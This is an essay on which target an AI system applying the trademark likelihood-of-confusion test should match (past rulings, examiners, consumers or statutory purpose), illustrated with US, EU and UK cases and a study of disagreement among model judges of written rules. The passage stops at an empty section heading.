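# Aligning automated systems to contested legal similarity standards such as likelihood of confusion

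## The likelihood-of-confusion test and who applies it

Likelihood of confusion is trademark law's test for whether two marks are too similar to coexist. A mark is a word, logo or other sign that shows buyers who a product comes from. Two marks fail the test when buyers would probably think the goods sold under them come from the same firm or from firms with a business link. Officials, judges and juries all apply the test, and trained people often reach different answers about the same two marks.

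Anyone who wants an AI system to apply the likelihood-of-confusion test, or who has to judge how well one does, must choose what counts as a right answer. The standard could be the rulings of past tribunals, the judgment of the officials who examine applications, the perceptions of real shoppers, or whatever result best serves the purpose of the statute. Patent offices face a similar problem when they search for prior art, the earlier publications and products that officials use to judge whether a claimed invention is new and non-obvious. A sensible choice depends on how the test works, who applies it, and what evidence they have.

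### What a mark does for buyers and sellers

*Are There as Many Trademark Offices as Trademark Examiners?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) uses a brand of sparkling water to explain the purpose of trademarks. A shopper who enjoyed TOPO CHICO can find it again by name, without studying every bottle in the shop. This works only while the brand's owner can stop others from using the name on confusingly similar products. If a rival could sell its own water as TOPO CHICO, shoppers would need a more laborious way to check what they were buying, and the original producer would lose part of its reward for keeping the quality steady.

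In the United States, the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board (TTAB) decides registration disputes. Its two overriding concerns are preventing buyers from mistaking where goods come from and protecting the owners of registered marks from commercial harm by a newcomer. Protection has limits because competitors cannot freely use a name that one firm owns. Under the EUIPO's *Guidelines for Examination of European Union Trade Marks* (2025), the handbook of the EU's trademark office, confusion requires the public to assume that the goods share a commercial origin or come from linked firms. It is not enough for a later mark to bring an earlier one to mind.

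### One pair of marks, from application to court

In an invented example, a company sells tea under MORNVALE (the earlier mark), which it registered years ago. A coffee roaster now starts selling under MORNDALE (the later mark) and wants to register that name.

The roaster files an application with the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). According to the Supreme Court's *B&B Hardware, Inc. v. Hargis Industries, Inc.* (2015), the application has to give the dates of first use, the goods and a drawing of the mark. The roaster writes "coffee" and submits the name in plain capitals, and both choices widen the claim. The Federal Circuit, the court of appeals for such cases, noted in *Fuente Marketing Ltd. v. Vaporous Technologies, LLC* (2026) that an owner who registers plain text may display the word in any font, size or colour. And if the applicant names no trade channels, the office doesn't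 assume any limit on them. The roaster sells only large sacks to restaurants, under a brown mountain logo, but the office still has to consider MORNDALE coffee in any lettering, on a supermarket shelf beside the tea.

An examiner makes the first decision on whether a mark can be registered. Under the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute of 1946, the examiner must refuse a mark if it resembles an earlier one so closely that its use on the applicant's goods is likely to cause confusion. The examiner works from the application, the register and documents that either the examiner or the applicant adds to the file. In one case before the TTAB, an examiner had refused CLUTCH for batteries and phone chargers because of three registered marks, including CHARGEPLAY CLUTCH. In the Federal Circuit case *In re Laurel Designs* (2026), the examiner cited the earlier mark SAZERAC against an application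 for SAZERAC STITCHES, and the TTAB accepted evidence about home-goods stores as proof that the two firms' goods and services were related. The examiner of MORNDALE could likewise use as evidence the websites of companies that sell tea and coffee under one brand.

Statutes, the USPTO's formal rules, past decisions and official orders bind a trademark examiner. The USPTO's *Trademark Manual of Examining Procedure* (2026) guides her daily work, but according to its foreword, its guidelines do not have the force of law. If she has a reasonable doubt about confusion, she must resolve it against the applicant. The Federal Circuit (2010) justified that rule on the ground that a newcomer can avoid confusion and is obliged to do so. A refusal may therefore rest on a reasonable doubt, which is weaker than a finding that shoppers would be confused.

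The outcome also depends partly on which examiner reviews the application. Frakes and Wasserman describe two applications for THE VEGAN BUTCHER, both for meat substitutes. One examiner refused the first because the phrase merely described the goods, and shortly afterwards a different examiner approved the second. That refusal was based on descriptiveness, not likelihood of confusion, but examiners decide both.

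If the examiner refuses MORNDALE, the roaster can appeal to the Board. If she approves it, the office publishes the mark in its Official Gazette, and anyone who believes the registration would damage them may file an opposition, a request that the office refuse the mark. The tea company files one. Much as in a lawsuit, both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and the tea company carries the burden of proof. But the Board decides on a written record. Its judges read transcripts instead of seeing witnesses in person, and they hear the lawyers if a party asks. The tea company can submit evidence the examiner never had, such as emails from customers who ordered coffee from the wrong firm.

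The losing side can appeal the Board's decision to the Federal Circuit or start a new action in a federal district court, where the parties can gather more evidence and a judge decides the question anew. The Federal Circuit upholds the Board's factual findings if a reasonable mind might accept the evidence for them as adequate, but it weighs those findings against each other itself.

In *Sunkist Growers, Inc. v. Intrastate Distributors, Inc.* (2025), the Federal Circuit reversed the Board's decision on the same record. The Board had compared KIST with SUNKIST and found that most of the relevant considerations favoured confusion, but it dismissed the opposition, partly because it thought KIST suggested a kiss and SUNKIST the sun. According to the law firm Finnegan, the judges found no support in the record for calling the marks dissimilar, and they thought the Board had given too much weight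 to the lack of reported mix-ups, which are hard to prove.

These proceedings concern registration. The tea company can also sue the roaster for infringement in a federal district court while the opposition is pending, and could do so even if it had never registered MORNVALE. In court, a judge or jury hears live witnesses, and the evidence covers everything the roaster does with the mark, including its sacks, its mountain logo, and its sales to restaurants.

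### The thirteen DuPont factors

The Board uses thirteen considerations, known as the DuPont factors, to decide whether confusion is likely. They come from *In re Application of E. I. DuPont DeNemours & Co.* (1973), decided by the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, the Federal Circuit's predecessor. DuPont wanted to register RALLY for a car polish and cleaner, but a company called Horizon owned RALLY for an all-purpose detergent. The two had agreed that DuPont would stay in car care and Horizon in household and commercial cleaning. The examiner refused registration anyway, and so did the Board, which reasoned that a private agreement could not override the public interest.

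The court reversed. It reasoned that confusion can occur only in the marketplace, so the office had no basis for discarding evidence from there, including agreements between the firms. It then listed the factors a decision-maker must consider when the record contains evidence on them. The factors below keep the court's numbers but are grouped for convenience.

| Group | Factors | For MORNVALE and MORNDALE |
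|---|---|---|
| The marks | (1) Similarity of the marks as wholes in appearance, sound, connotation and commercial impression | One letter apart, and "vale" and "dale" both mean valley |
| The goods and how people buy them | (2) Similarity and nature of the goods; (3) similarity of trade channels; (4) conditions of sale and type of buyer, from impulse to careful purchase | Tea and coffee, both cheap and often quick purchases, unless the application limits coffee to the restaurant trade |
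| Strength of the earlier mark | (5) Its fame, shown by sales, advertising and length of use; (6) number and nature of similar marks on similar goods | How many shoppers know the tea, and whether other drinks have names in MORN- |
| Experience in the market | (7) Actual confusion; (8) time during which both marks were in use without evidence of confusion, and under what conditions | Misdirected orders, or several years without any |
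| Position of the two firms | (9) Variety of goods that carry the mark; (10) dealings between the owners, such as consent, agreements, transfers or long delay in objecting; (11) the applicant's right to exclude others from its mark | Whether the tea company also sells biscuits as MORNVALE, and whether it ever agreed to share the market |
| Remainder | (12) Extent of possible confusion, trivial or substantial; (13) any other established fact about the effect of use | Anything else a party can prove |

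The court did not weight or rank the factors on the list. Any factor may dominate a particular case, and the judges accepted that "reasonable men may differ" about how much one piece of evidence should count. Some disagreement would therefore remain even if every decider were careful. Later courts addressed which factors the Board must consider. Under the Federal Circuit's *Apex Bank v. CC Serve Corp.* (2025), the Board may skip factors that are irrelevant or on which it has no evidence. *Federal Circuit to TTAB* (Uffelman and Esquenet, 2019) summarises for practitioners a ruling that the Board must consider any factor on which a party has supplied evidence. Reichert argues in *Doctrine, Data, and the Death of DuPont* that, in practice, the first two factors decide nearly every case.

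Each federal court of appeals has its own list of factors for infringement cases. The best known, according to Reichert, are the Polaroid factors in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Sleekcraft factors in the Ninth, which includes California. The eight Polaroid factors are the strength of the earlier mark, the similarity of the marks, the closeness of the products, the chance that the earlier owner will expand into the later firm's market, actual confusion, the later firm's good faith, the quality of its product, and the sophistication of the buyers. Most of these have a counterpart among the DuPont factors, but good faith has none by name. Under that factor, a judge in New York could ask whether the roaster chose MORNDALE to profit from the tea, which cannot be determined from the words of the two marks. A treatise from the legal publisher PLI warns against reducing any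 of these lists to the similarity of the marks, even though that factor is central.

### The global assessment in the EU

In the EU, the trade mark office refuses a later mark for likelihood of confusion only if the owner of the earlier mark opposes it, and the parties have to supply the facts. A panel called the Opposition Division decides first. The loser can appeal to a Board of Appeal inside the office and then to the General Court in Luxembourg.

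These bodies make what EU law calls a global assessment, a single judgment that considers every relevant circumstance. In the steps EUIPO sets out, the decision-maker compares the goods, identifies the relevant public and how attentive it is, compares the look, sound and meaning of the two signs, assesses how distinctive the earlier mark is, and only then weighs the results together. The assessment is made from the viewpoint of the average consumer, who is reasonably attentive but seldom sees the marks side by side and so relies on an imperfect memory of them. EUIPO regards likelihood of confusion as a legal concept and not purely an empirical one. The test is met if a significant part of the public might be confused.

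The principle of interdependence connects the steps. Close similarity of the goods can make up for weaker similarity of the signs, and vice versa. If the roaster sold tea instead of coffee, even a looser variation such as MOORVALLEY might be too close to MORNVALE. EUIPO's rule of thumb is that confusion is likely when the signs and the goods are both similar to an average degree, buyers pay average attention, and the earlier mark is normally distinctive. If either similarity is lower, another factor must compensate. Higher attention makes confusion less likely, since careful buyers make fewer mistakes.

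EUIPO denies that anyone can fix the weights in this test in advance, even though the test resembles a formula. Appearance counts for more with clothes, which people choose by sight, and sound counts for more with drinks that customers order in a noisy bar. Interdependence does not guarantee a result either. SONANCE survived a challenge from the owner of CONLANCE although the goods were identical. The signs looked alike to an average degree at most and sounded only slightly alike, and German buyers would connect SONANCE with sound, while CONLANCE meant nothing to them. AquaPerfect, by contrast, failed against waterPerfect, where the signs were similar to an average degree in appearance, sound and meaning. A lawyer can explain both results afterwards, but predicting them from spelling distance would be much harder.

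### How distinctive a mark is

Under both systems, a more distinctive earlier mark gets wider protection. US lawyers sort marks by distinctiveness on a scale that the Second Circuit set out in *Abercrombie & Fitch Co. v. Hunting World* (1976). Several datasets for testing language models on trademark law use this scale because it gives each mark a single short answer.

Generic terms rank lowest. They are the ordinary names of the goods, such as COFFEE for coffee, and no one can own them. Descriptive terms state a feature of the goods, such as CREAMY for yoghurt, and earn protection only once buyers see them as a brand. Suggestive terms, such as COPPERTONE for sun cream, hint at a feature and leave the buyer to make the connection. Arbitrary marks are existing words with no bearing on the goods, such as APPLE for computers. Fanciful marks, such as KODAK, are words invented to serve as marks.

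A word's place on the distinctiveness scale depends on the goods it is used for. The Second Circuit gave the example of IVORY, which is generic for things carved from elephant tusks and arbitrary for soap. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. MORNVALE for tea could be considered fanciful because it is a newly coined word, or suggestive because people drink tea in the morning.

The relevant audience also matters. In the General Court's *Group Pack sp. z o.o. v European Union Intellectual Property Office* (2025), the applicant for LUX 1991 faced the earlier mark LUX TOOLS, both for household goods such as foil and sponges. The applicant argued that "lux" was weak because buyers would read it as short for "luxury". The court disagreed for Italian and Spanish speakers, because their words for luxury, *lusso* and *lujo*, are too different from the English word for anyone to presume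 the link, and because consumers do not associate kitchen sponges with luxury. The court inferred how these consumers would understand "lux" from their vocabulary and the nature of the goods.

### When registration and infringement part ways

As the roaster's case shows, the same two marks can raise different questions before the Board and in court. The Board compares what the application and the earlier registration contain. The law firm Thompson Coburn's *Don't underestimate the importance of TTAB proceedings* contrasts this with infringement suits, where courts routinely consider the lettering, customers and sales channels of the real market. The Board may find MORNDALE for "coffee" too close to MORNVALE, even if the restaurant chefs who buy the roaster's coffee in sacks with a mountain on them never think of the tea. Conversely, if the opposition failed and the roaster then copied the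 tea company's green tins, a court could find confusion where the Board had found none.

*B&B Hardware* concerned whether a decision on likelihood of confusion by the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board binds a court in an infringement suit. B&B had registered SEALTIGHT for metal fasteners in the aerospace industry. Hargis applied to register SEALTITE for self-drilling screws used in metal and timber-framed buildings, and B&B opposed. The Board found that SEALTIGHT was not famous, that the products had different uses, that the marks were very similar and that customers had perhaps sometimes confused them. It gave most weight to the marks and the goods and refused registration. B&B had also sued Hargis for infringement, and the jury in that case found no likelihood of confusion.

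B&B argued that the Board's ruling should have settled the matter before the jury heard it. The doctrine of issue preclusion bars parties from relitigating an issue that they properly contested and a tribunal decided. The Eighth Circuit refused to apply it, partly because the Board had used different factors from the court's and had relied too heavily on how the marks looked and sounded.

The Supreme Court reversed 7–2. It held that registration and infringement share one legal standard because the statutory language is essentially the same, Congress had used such language for registration since 1881, and a district judge in an infringement suit can also cancel a registration. Small differences between lists of factors do not create a second standard. The Board's ruling therefore binds a later court if the Board considered materially the same uses of the marks and the ordinary conditions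 for preclusion are met. If actual use differs materially from the use in the application, the Board has decided a different issue and its ruling does not bind the court.

Justice Ginsburg joined the opinion on the understanding that this second situation is common, since the Board often compares marks in the abstract. Justice Thomas dissented because he saw no good reason to think that Congress in 1946 meant an agency's rulings to bind the courts at all.

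Under the majority's rule, the roaster could not escape an adverse Board decision by changing a trivial detail of its label, but it might well get a new hearing because of its restaurant-only trade. The Court also accepted that preclusion protects wrong decisions as firmly as right ones, so a ruling can be final and bind both firms even if it is incorrect. This matters for any plan to treat rulings as the right answers for an automated system.

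### Labelled examples

An AI system can learn a test like this one from labelled examples. An example might list the marks MORNVALE and MORNDALE and the goods tea and coffee, with somebody's answer, such as "confusion likely", as the label. During training, a program compares the system's outputs with the labels and adjusts the system's internal numbers to bring the two closer. The developers hold back other examples as a test set and count how often the system's answers match the labels there. They can also give a test set to a general-purpose language model that was never trained on trademark examples. In either case the score measures only agreement with the labels, so whoever supplies the labels decides what counts as a mistake. The examples also have to record enough of what the original decision-maker knew. If a dataset kept only the marks and the goods, SEALTIGHT and SEALTITE could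 appear twice, once with the Board's answer and once with the jury's.

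## Choosing what the system should match

A target is what a developer wants a system's answers to match. The four candidates are past rulings, examiners' judgment, consumers' perception and the statute's purpose. They often lead to the same answer. When they don't, choosing between them means taking a side in an old argument about what makes a legal answer correct.

### Clear cases and unsettled ones

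In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued in the *Harvard Law Review* about an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of doubtful ones. A car is a vehicle, but roller skates may or may not be. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this property of legal words open texture. He thought judges have to make a choice where the wording gives no answer, but that sceptics exaggerated the problem. Course notes from Pomona College summarise his reply as saying that a law can be unclear at the edges and still be easy to follow most of the time.

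"Likely to cause confusion" also has a core of clear cases. The TRIPS agreement, the main trade treaty on intellectual property, requires courts to presume confusion when someone uses an identical sign for identical goods. A second tea called MORNVALE would fall under this rule. A tractor called BRISTOW would clearly not cause confusion, and MORNDALE coffee falls between the two. Clear cases affect test scores whatever target the system is meant to match. If nine in ten pairs in a test set are clear, a system can score 90 per cent while getting every contested pair wrong.

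Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, denied that words alone fix even the core of a rule's meaning. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park, and local patriots mount a working military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without consulting the rule's purpose.

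In a comparable trademark case, a Mr Reed sold scarves marked ARSENAL from a stall near the football club's ground, with a notice that they were not official goods. The word and the goods were the same as the club's, but Reed argued that fans read the name as a badge of allegiance and not as a sign of who made the scarf. The EU's Court of Justice considered whether his use threatened the mark's function of guaranteeing where goods come from, and concluded that it did. The notice did not change this, because people might come across the scarves away from the stall. The case supports Fuller's point, since the court needed the purpose to decide a case that the wording seemed to settle. Hart could fairly answer that few sellers of identical goods have an argument like Reed's.

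### Past rulings and law as prediction

The strongest case for using past rulings as labels comes from Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later sat on the US Supreme Court. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he advised law students to look at law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for moral axioms and only wants to know what the courts are likely to do to him. Holmes wrote that prophecies about what the courts will do were all he meant by the law. On this view a ruling is an excellent label, because it records a tribunal's decision, which is what legal knowledge is about. If the Board refuses MORNDALE, the roaster has no registration, however weak the Board's reasoning.

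But the prediction view fails for a judge who has to decide the case. If the law is only a forecast of what the court will do, her question becomes "what am I going to decide?" Either answer will come true once she gives it, so the forecast cannot help her choose, and none of her rulings could be mistaken. A trial judge might try to predict the court of appeal instead, but the highest court would still have this problem because there is no court above it to predict.

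Hart made a related point in *The Concept of Law* using the example of a scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but players can still say he got it wrong, because he is applying a scoring rule that exists apart from his rulings. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, he would have nothing to apply and it would be a different game. The US Supreme Court relied on the same distinction in *B&B Hardware* when it accepted that a wrong decision can bind the parties as firmly as a right one.

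Holmes can be partly defended because he was describing the work of lawyers who advise clients, and his account of judging is different. He wrote that a judgment about the worth of competing policies lies behind the logical form of a decision, and that judges often don't notice making it. He thought it a mistake to treat dissent as though one side had simply made a calculation error. His theory therefore supports using rulings as the target for a forecast, but it gives a judge no target. She can still check how tribunals treated similar pairs so that she treats like cases alike. How well published rulings represent ordinary disputes is a separate, empirical question.

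### Examiners' judgment

Examiners handle everyday applications, including the easy ones that nobody appeals. They also decide from the documents on file, which are close to what an AI system would receive. If the system is meant to help a trademark office with its daily work, it makes sense for it to match examiners' decisions.

An examiner has less authority than anyone who reviews her decisions, and her colleagues may disagree with her. Two examiners reached opposite results on THE VEGAN BUTCHER, and a developer has no obvious reason to copy whichever one was assigned the file. The developer could ask several examiners the same question about the same file and record how they split. This would reduce the influence of one person's quirks, but not of a habit the whole office shares. Examiners' judgment is therefore a good guide to careful practice, but a poor one where a court has told the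 office that its practice is wrong.

### What consumers perceive

The wording of the Lanham Act supports matching the system to consumers' reactions. The test in section 2(d), which Katyal and Kesari (2020) quote in *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence, and the Role of the Private Sector*, covers marks likely "to cause mistake, or to deceive" as well as those likely to cause confusion. These are effects on shoppers, and officials only estimate whether they will occur. If good evidence about shoppers contradicts an official's estimate, it is hard to see why the system should match the estimate.

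The main objection is that researchers cannot interview the law's average consumer. Lord Justice Arnold, a trademark specialist on the English Court of Appeal, described this consumer as "both a legal construct and a normative benchmark". Lord Briggs and Lord Stephens (2025) adopted his account in *Iconix Luxembourg Holdings SARL v Dream Pairs Europe Inc and another*, a UK Supreme Court judgment. The consumer is a construct because judges exclude careless and ill-informed buyers, as well as experts and excessively careful ones. It is a benchmark because judges use it to balance the interests of mark owners, their competitors and the public. The Court of Appeal had earlier said that the average consumer "is not a statistical test", in guidance that Lambert (2023), a barrister, quotes in the case note *Trade Marks*. For ordinary goods, judges may rely on their own common sense without hearing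 from any consumers.

These rules limit what a survey can settle, because they determine whose perceptions matter and how much confusion is too much. A survey can still measure how those people see a logo. A judge who finds that reasonably attentive shoppers would not mistake MORNDALE for MORNVALE is making a claim about people, and evidence could show that she is wrong. Suppose a sound survey found that 15 per cent of attentive tea buyers thought the coffee came from the tea company. English courts find infringement if a "significant proportion" of the relevant public is likely to be confused, even when many others are not. A court would still have to decide whether 15 per cent was significant.

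### The purpose of the statute

A rule's purpose helps decide cases that its drafters didn't foresee, and it gives critics a standard for judging rulings, examiners and surveys. Another of Fuller's examples is a rule against sleeping in railway stations. At three in the morning, a passenger waiting for a delayed train nods off sitting upright. Another man has settled in for the night with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Anyone who labels these cases by the rule's wording alone will punish the passenger and let the other man stay.

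But trademark law serves buyers, mark owners and competitors, whose interests can conflict. Refusing to register MORNDALE might spare a few shoppers some confusion but deprive the roaster of a brand it built honestly. The statute doesn't specify how to weigh these interests against each other, so a developer who labels examples by the law's purpose may just be building a personal view of competition policy into the system.

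The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a way to constrain appeals to a law's purpose. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he compared judges to novelists who write a book together, one chapter each. Each new chapter has to fit the earlier ones and should make the novel as good as it can be. A judge likewise needs a reading of the law that fits enough of the statutes and past decisions. If several readings fit, she should choose the one that best justifies those statutes and decisions as a matter of political morality. She can't invent a new trademark policy, because her reading has to fit existing law, and she has to justify old results before repeating them.

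Dworkin imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, with unlimited time and ability to find the interpretation that best fits and justifies past legal decisions. Real judges weigh fit and justification differently and will sometimes disagree. Hart's view implies that a truly unsettled pair has no correct label until somebody with authority decides it, while Dworkin's implies that it has one, though nobody can prove which to everyone's satisfaction. Under either view, a developer should keep contested pairs separate from clear ones and be slow to count an answer as an error merely because it matches the losing side.

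### Forecasting, retrieving and deciding

The choice becomes easier once the developer knows what the system is for. The roaster might ask a lawyer whether MORNDALE is worth the cost of an application. The answer depends on what the office will do, including any mistakes it tends to make. The system should therefore match recent rulings by the body that will decide, on records like the roaster's, even when those rulings are wrong. If the roaster is more worried about an infringement suit, the system should match court rulings instead.

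A system that helps an examiner search for earlier marks should match what careful examiners would want to see before they decide, which includes many marks that would not justify a refusal. It should show the examiner MORNVALE and leave the question of confusion to her. Adding MORNING DEW does little harm, because she can dismiss it in seconds.

Katyal and Kesari studied retrieval of this kind by comparing how well the USPTO's public search system of the time and four private services, Corsearch, Markify, Trademarkia and TrademarkNow, found potential conflicts under section 2(d). They describe the office's system as often incomplete. Markify funded the work, though they state that they had full control of it. Even a perfect score on such a test would show only that a service finds the marks worth reviewing, not that it can identify which of them should block an application.

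A system that decides cases, or drafts decisions for an official to sign, has to reach legally justifiable results. It should aim to serve the statute's purpose within the limits set by binding precedent, and treat consumers' perceptions as evidence about the facts. Matching an office's past decisions is not enough, because the system would reproduce their errors. Once the system's decisions entered the record, developers would also be training its successor partly on its output.

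People can also use a tool built for one job to do another. Suppose a forecasting tool shows an examiner that the office refuses 82 per cent of similar applications. If she refuses the MORNDALE application for that reason, she has treated a forecast as a legal ground for refusal.

### What legal authority can rank

Lawyers rank legal sources by authority, and a developer can use the same ranking. In the United States, the Lanham Act comes first. Supreme Court and Federal Circuit rulings interpreting it bind the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board and USPTO examiners. The USPTO's manual ranks below those rulings, and an individual examiner's view comes last. If an examiner's refusal rests on a reading of the Act that the Federal Circuit has since rejected, the developer should drop or correct the label taken from that refusal. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*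 (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes hierarchy and precedent as two of the ways legal systems keep interpretation consistent, and argues that methods for training AI systems on written principles lack comparable safeguards.

The ranking works well for questions of law, such as whether a tribunal may consider an agreement between two firms. It is much less useful for comparing MORNVALE and MORNDALE, because the sources with the most authority are also the least specific. The Act states the test in a few words, and the *DuPont* decision lists thirteen factors without weights. Only the examiner, who is near the bottom of the ranking, has to decide each application she receives. Consumers are not in the ranking, because their perceptions are facts to which the law applies, not a source of law.

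The ranking of courts can also change. UK courts once had to follow the EU's Court of Justice on trademark questions. Since Brexit, the EU court's decisions are only persuasive in the UK Supreme Court. A developer who mixes rulings from before and after such a change needs to record the date of each one.

### Iconix v Dream Pairs

Iconix owns Umbro, the sportswear brand whose double-diamond logo has appeared on football boots in the UK since 1987. From late 2018 Dream Pairs sold footwear in the UK, nearly all of it through Amazon, under a logo of its own. Iconix sued for infringement, and the trial judge described the Dream Pairs logo as a tilted, broken, slightly rounded square with a P-like shape in the middle. According to Lambert (2024), in a second case note also titled *Trade Marks*, Dream Pairs sold 4,802 pairs of adult football boots with the logo in four years.

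Mr Justice Miles dismissed the claim in March 2023. The goods were the same and the Umbro marks were highly distinctive, which favoured Iconix, but he found the similarity "very faint indeed". He thought that even photographs of the boots taken at an angle showed hardly any resemblance. He reached the same view about how the boots would look to people who saw them on someone else's feet after the sale.

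The Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge in January 2024. Lord Justice Arnold reasoned that when a person looks down at another player's boots, the logo's tilted square appears flatter and more like a diamond. The court called the judge's finding on similarity irrational for any view other than square-on. It then made its own assessment, found a "moderately high level of similarity", and held that a significant proportion of consumers would probably be confused.

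In June 2025 the UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision, even though it agreed with the Court of Appeal on the disputed points of law. Dream Pairs had argued that confusion after a sale should count only if it affects a later purchase or choice of goods. Briggs and Stephens rejected that limit with arguments that resemble Dworkin's two tests. They found no support for it in earlier EU rulings, and it fit poorly with a statute that lists advertising and importing among the ways to infringe. They also reasoned from the purpose of a mark, which is to show where goods come from, that the damage is complete once the average consumer is confused about origin, whether or not anyone buys the wrong goods as a result.

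The court gave no view of its own on the boots. An appeal court in England may not redo this kind of assessment merely because it would have weighed things differently. It must find an identifiable flaw, such as a gap in logic or a failure to consider something important. Briggs and Stephens found no such flaw because the trial judge had considered the angles from which the boots would be seen. The logo also appeared on the tongue of the boot, so a viewer who saw the side logo flattened would see the one on top more squarely. They readily accepted that reasonable judges might differ about the similarity.

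| Target | Answer in *Iconix v Dream Pairs* | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Past rulings | No infringement from March 2023, infringement from January 2024, no infringement from June 2025 | Each appeal |
| Examiners' judgment | None on record | Asking a panel of examiners |
| Consumers' perception | Unknown | Better evidence, or a change in how well people know the logos |
| Purpose of the statute | Confusion after sale counts, but purpose cannot show whether this logo causes it | A new reading of the law |

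A dataset that stored only the final outcome would record "no confusion" and omit the disagreement among the judges. Four judges gave their own answer on whether confusion was likely. Three, all in the Court of Appeal, said yes, but the answer of the one who said no prevailed. The final label means that his answer was permissible. A label from the Federal Circuit can mean something stronger, because that court weighs the Board's factual findings itself. For a lawyer forecasting English cases, the June 2025 result is the right label, and the earlier reversal is useful evidence of how uncertain such cases are. For a system meant to decide whether two logos are confusingly similar, the case is better used as an example of reasonable disagreement.

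The examiner row is empty because UK examiners do not refuse a mark because of an earlier one unless the earlier owner opposes it. Dream Pairs had registered its logo as a UK trade mark, but registration alone does not show whether an examiner thought the logo was far enough from Umbro's. A program that scraped the register might mistake the registration for an official finding that it was.

There was little evidence about consumers. The trial judge gave little weight either to the examples of confusion or to its apparent absence. Iconix also pointed to a YouTube reviewer who had linked the two brands, but the judge noted that the link appeared only if the viewer squinted too much. A useful experiment could test Lord Justice Arnold's claim about the flattened square directly by showing people the boots being worn, from head height, and without an Umbro logo beside them.

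### AI research on ambiguous rules

AI developers face a similar problem when they train models to follow written principles. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of rules, a model judges which responses comply, and those judgments become training data. If a rule is ambiguous, the model's interpretation of it becomes the target even though no one chose it.

He and colleagues measured how much such readings vary. They took 56 rules from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models and rewrote them as plain requirements, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one on equality and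 one on wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

The researchers scored disagreement with Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a group splits. If a share *p* of the judges answer "complies" and the rest answer "does not comply", the entropy in bits is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

It is 0 when all five models agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two. The formula does not depend on which side is right.

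The team tried two ways to lower the score. In the first, they told every model to use the same interpretive strategy, chosen from twelve based on legal practice. These included a narrow reading close to the text and a broad reading guided by purpose. They tested this on the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was generally highest, or close to it, when the models had no strategy to follow. How much a strategy helped depended on the rule, and only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit. If a developer doesn't specify a strategy, the models still use a default, which in this test was mostly a broad reading, though on a few rules most models read narrowly.

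The second method used a smaller model to reword the rules and kept the wordings that reduced disagreement among twelve versions of one judge model, each prompted with a different strategy. Average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033 on the rule about threats to humanity, and from 0.265 to 0.027 on a rule about torture and slavery. But the new wording plainly weakened that last rule. The original required responses to "discourage and oppose" such treatment, while the revision only forbids them to promote or condone it, so a neutral encyclopaedia entry on slavery could break the original but satisfy the revision. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial shift in meaning.

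More consistent judgments need not match what the rulemaker intended, as He and colleagues acknowledge. In trademark law, if a developer told five models to find confusion whenever two marks differ by a single letter, the models would agree almost perfectly while ignoring the goods, the buyers and everything else in the *DuPont* list. An office can find unclear passages in its guidance by checking where models disagree, but it needs one of the four targets to tell whether clarifying a passage has also improved it.

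A trademark office cannot rewrite the Lanham Act, and clearer instructions would not remove every dispute. The UK Supreme Court's ruling on confusion after sale clarified a rule that a developer could put in a prompt. But Mr Justice Miles and the Court of Appeal had both accepted that the boots' appearance after sale mattered, and they disagreed about whether a tilted square looks like a diamond when seen from above on somebody's foot.

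## Using past rulings as labels

A system that forecasts the Board's decisions needs past decisions to learn from, and the Board publishes them in an online reading room. An opinion may run to dozens of pages and compare several pairs of marks, and the Board may decide the case on a ground other than confusion. To turn an opinion into a label, somebody has to reduce it to a few fields, and each choice they make affects what a system can learn.

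### From opinions to examples

The developer first decides which rulings to keep. Reichert, a law professor at Southern Illinois University who has coded about 4,000 Board decisions, kept only oppositions and cancellations (requests to remove a mark from the register). He included opinions that do not bind later panels, because they make up the vast majority of the Board's output and show its routine practice. He left out appeals from examiners' refusals, where the Board sees little evidence from the marketplace, as well as preliminary orders and cases decided on other grounds. For example, if the tea company lost because it could not prove that it had used MORNVALE first, the outcome "opposition dismissed" would not show whether MORNDALE is confusing.

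The next step is to give each pair of marks its own row in the dataset. Suppose the tea company relies on two registrations, MORNVALE for tea and MORNVALE KITCHEN for saucepans. The Board might find MORNDALE coffee too close to the tea but not to the saucepans, and the opposition would still succeed. A dataset with one row per opinion would then label both pairs "confusion". If the Board stops after the tea because that is enough to decide the case, the developer should leave the label for the saucepans blank.

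For each row, a coder should record in separate columns the evidence the Board had, what it found on each factor, and its conclusion. The roaster who asks for a forecast can supply evidence, such as sales figures or a list of other drinks with names that start with MORN-. He can't supply the Board's findings, because the Board hasn't made them yet. A forecasting system that relies on the findings column will therefore be useless to him, even though it will do well in testing.

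Finally, the developer holds out the later years, for instance by training on decisions up to 2021 and testing on those from 2022 onwards. This imitates real use and shows whether the system copes with changes in the law. A random split is an easier test, because it can put one comparison from an opinion in the training set and another in the test set. The same judges decided both on the same record, so training on one gives the system a clue to the other. This holds even though the Board treats each comparison as distinct, which is Reichert's reason for arguing that multiple comparisons per opinion cause no statistical trouble. If the system uses a general-purpose language model, the test years should also fall after the model's training data ends, as it may have memorised published rulings.

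### What readers found by hand

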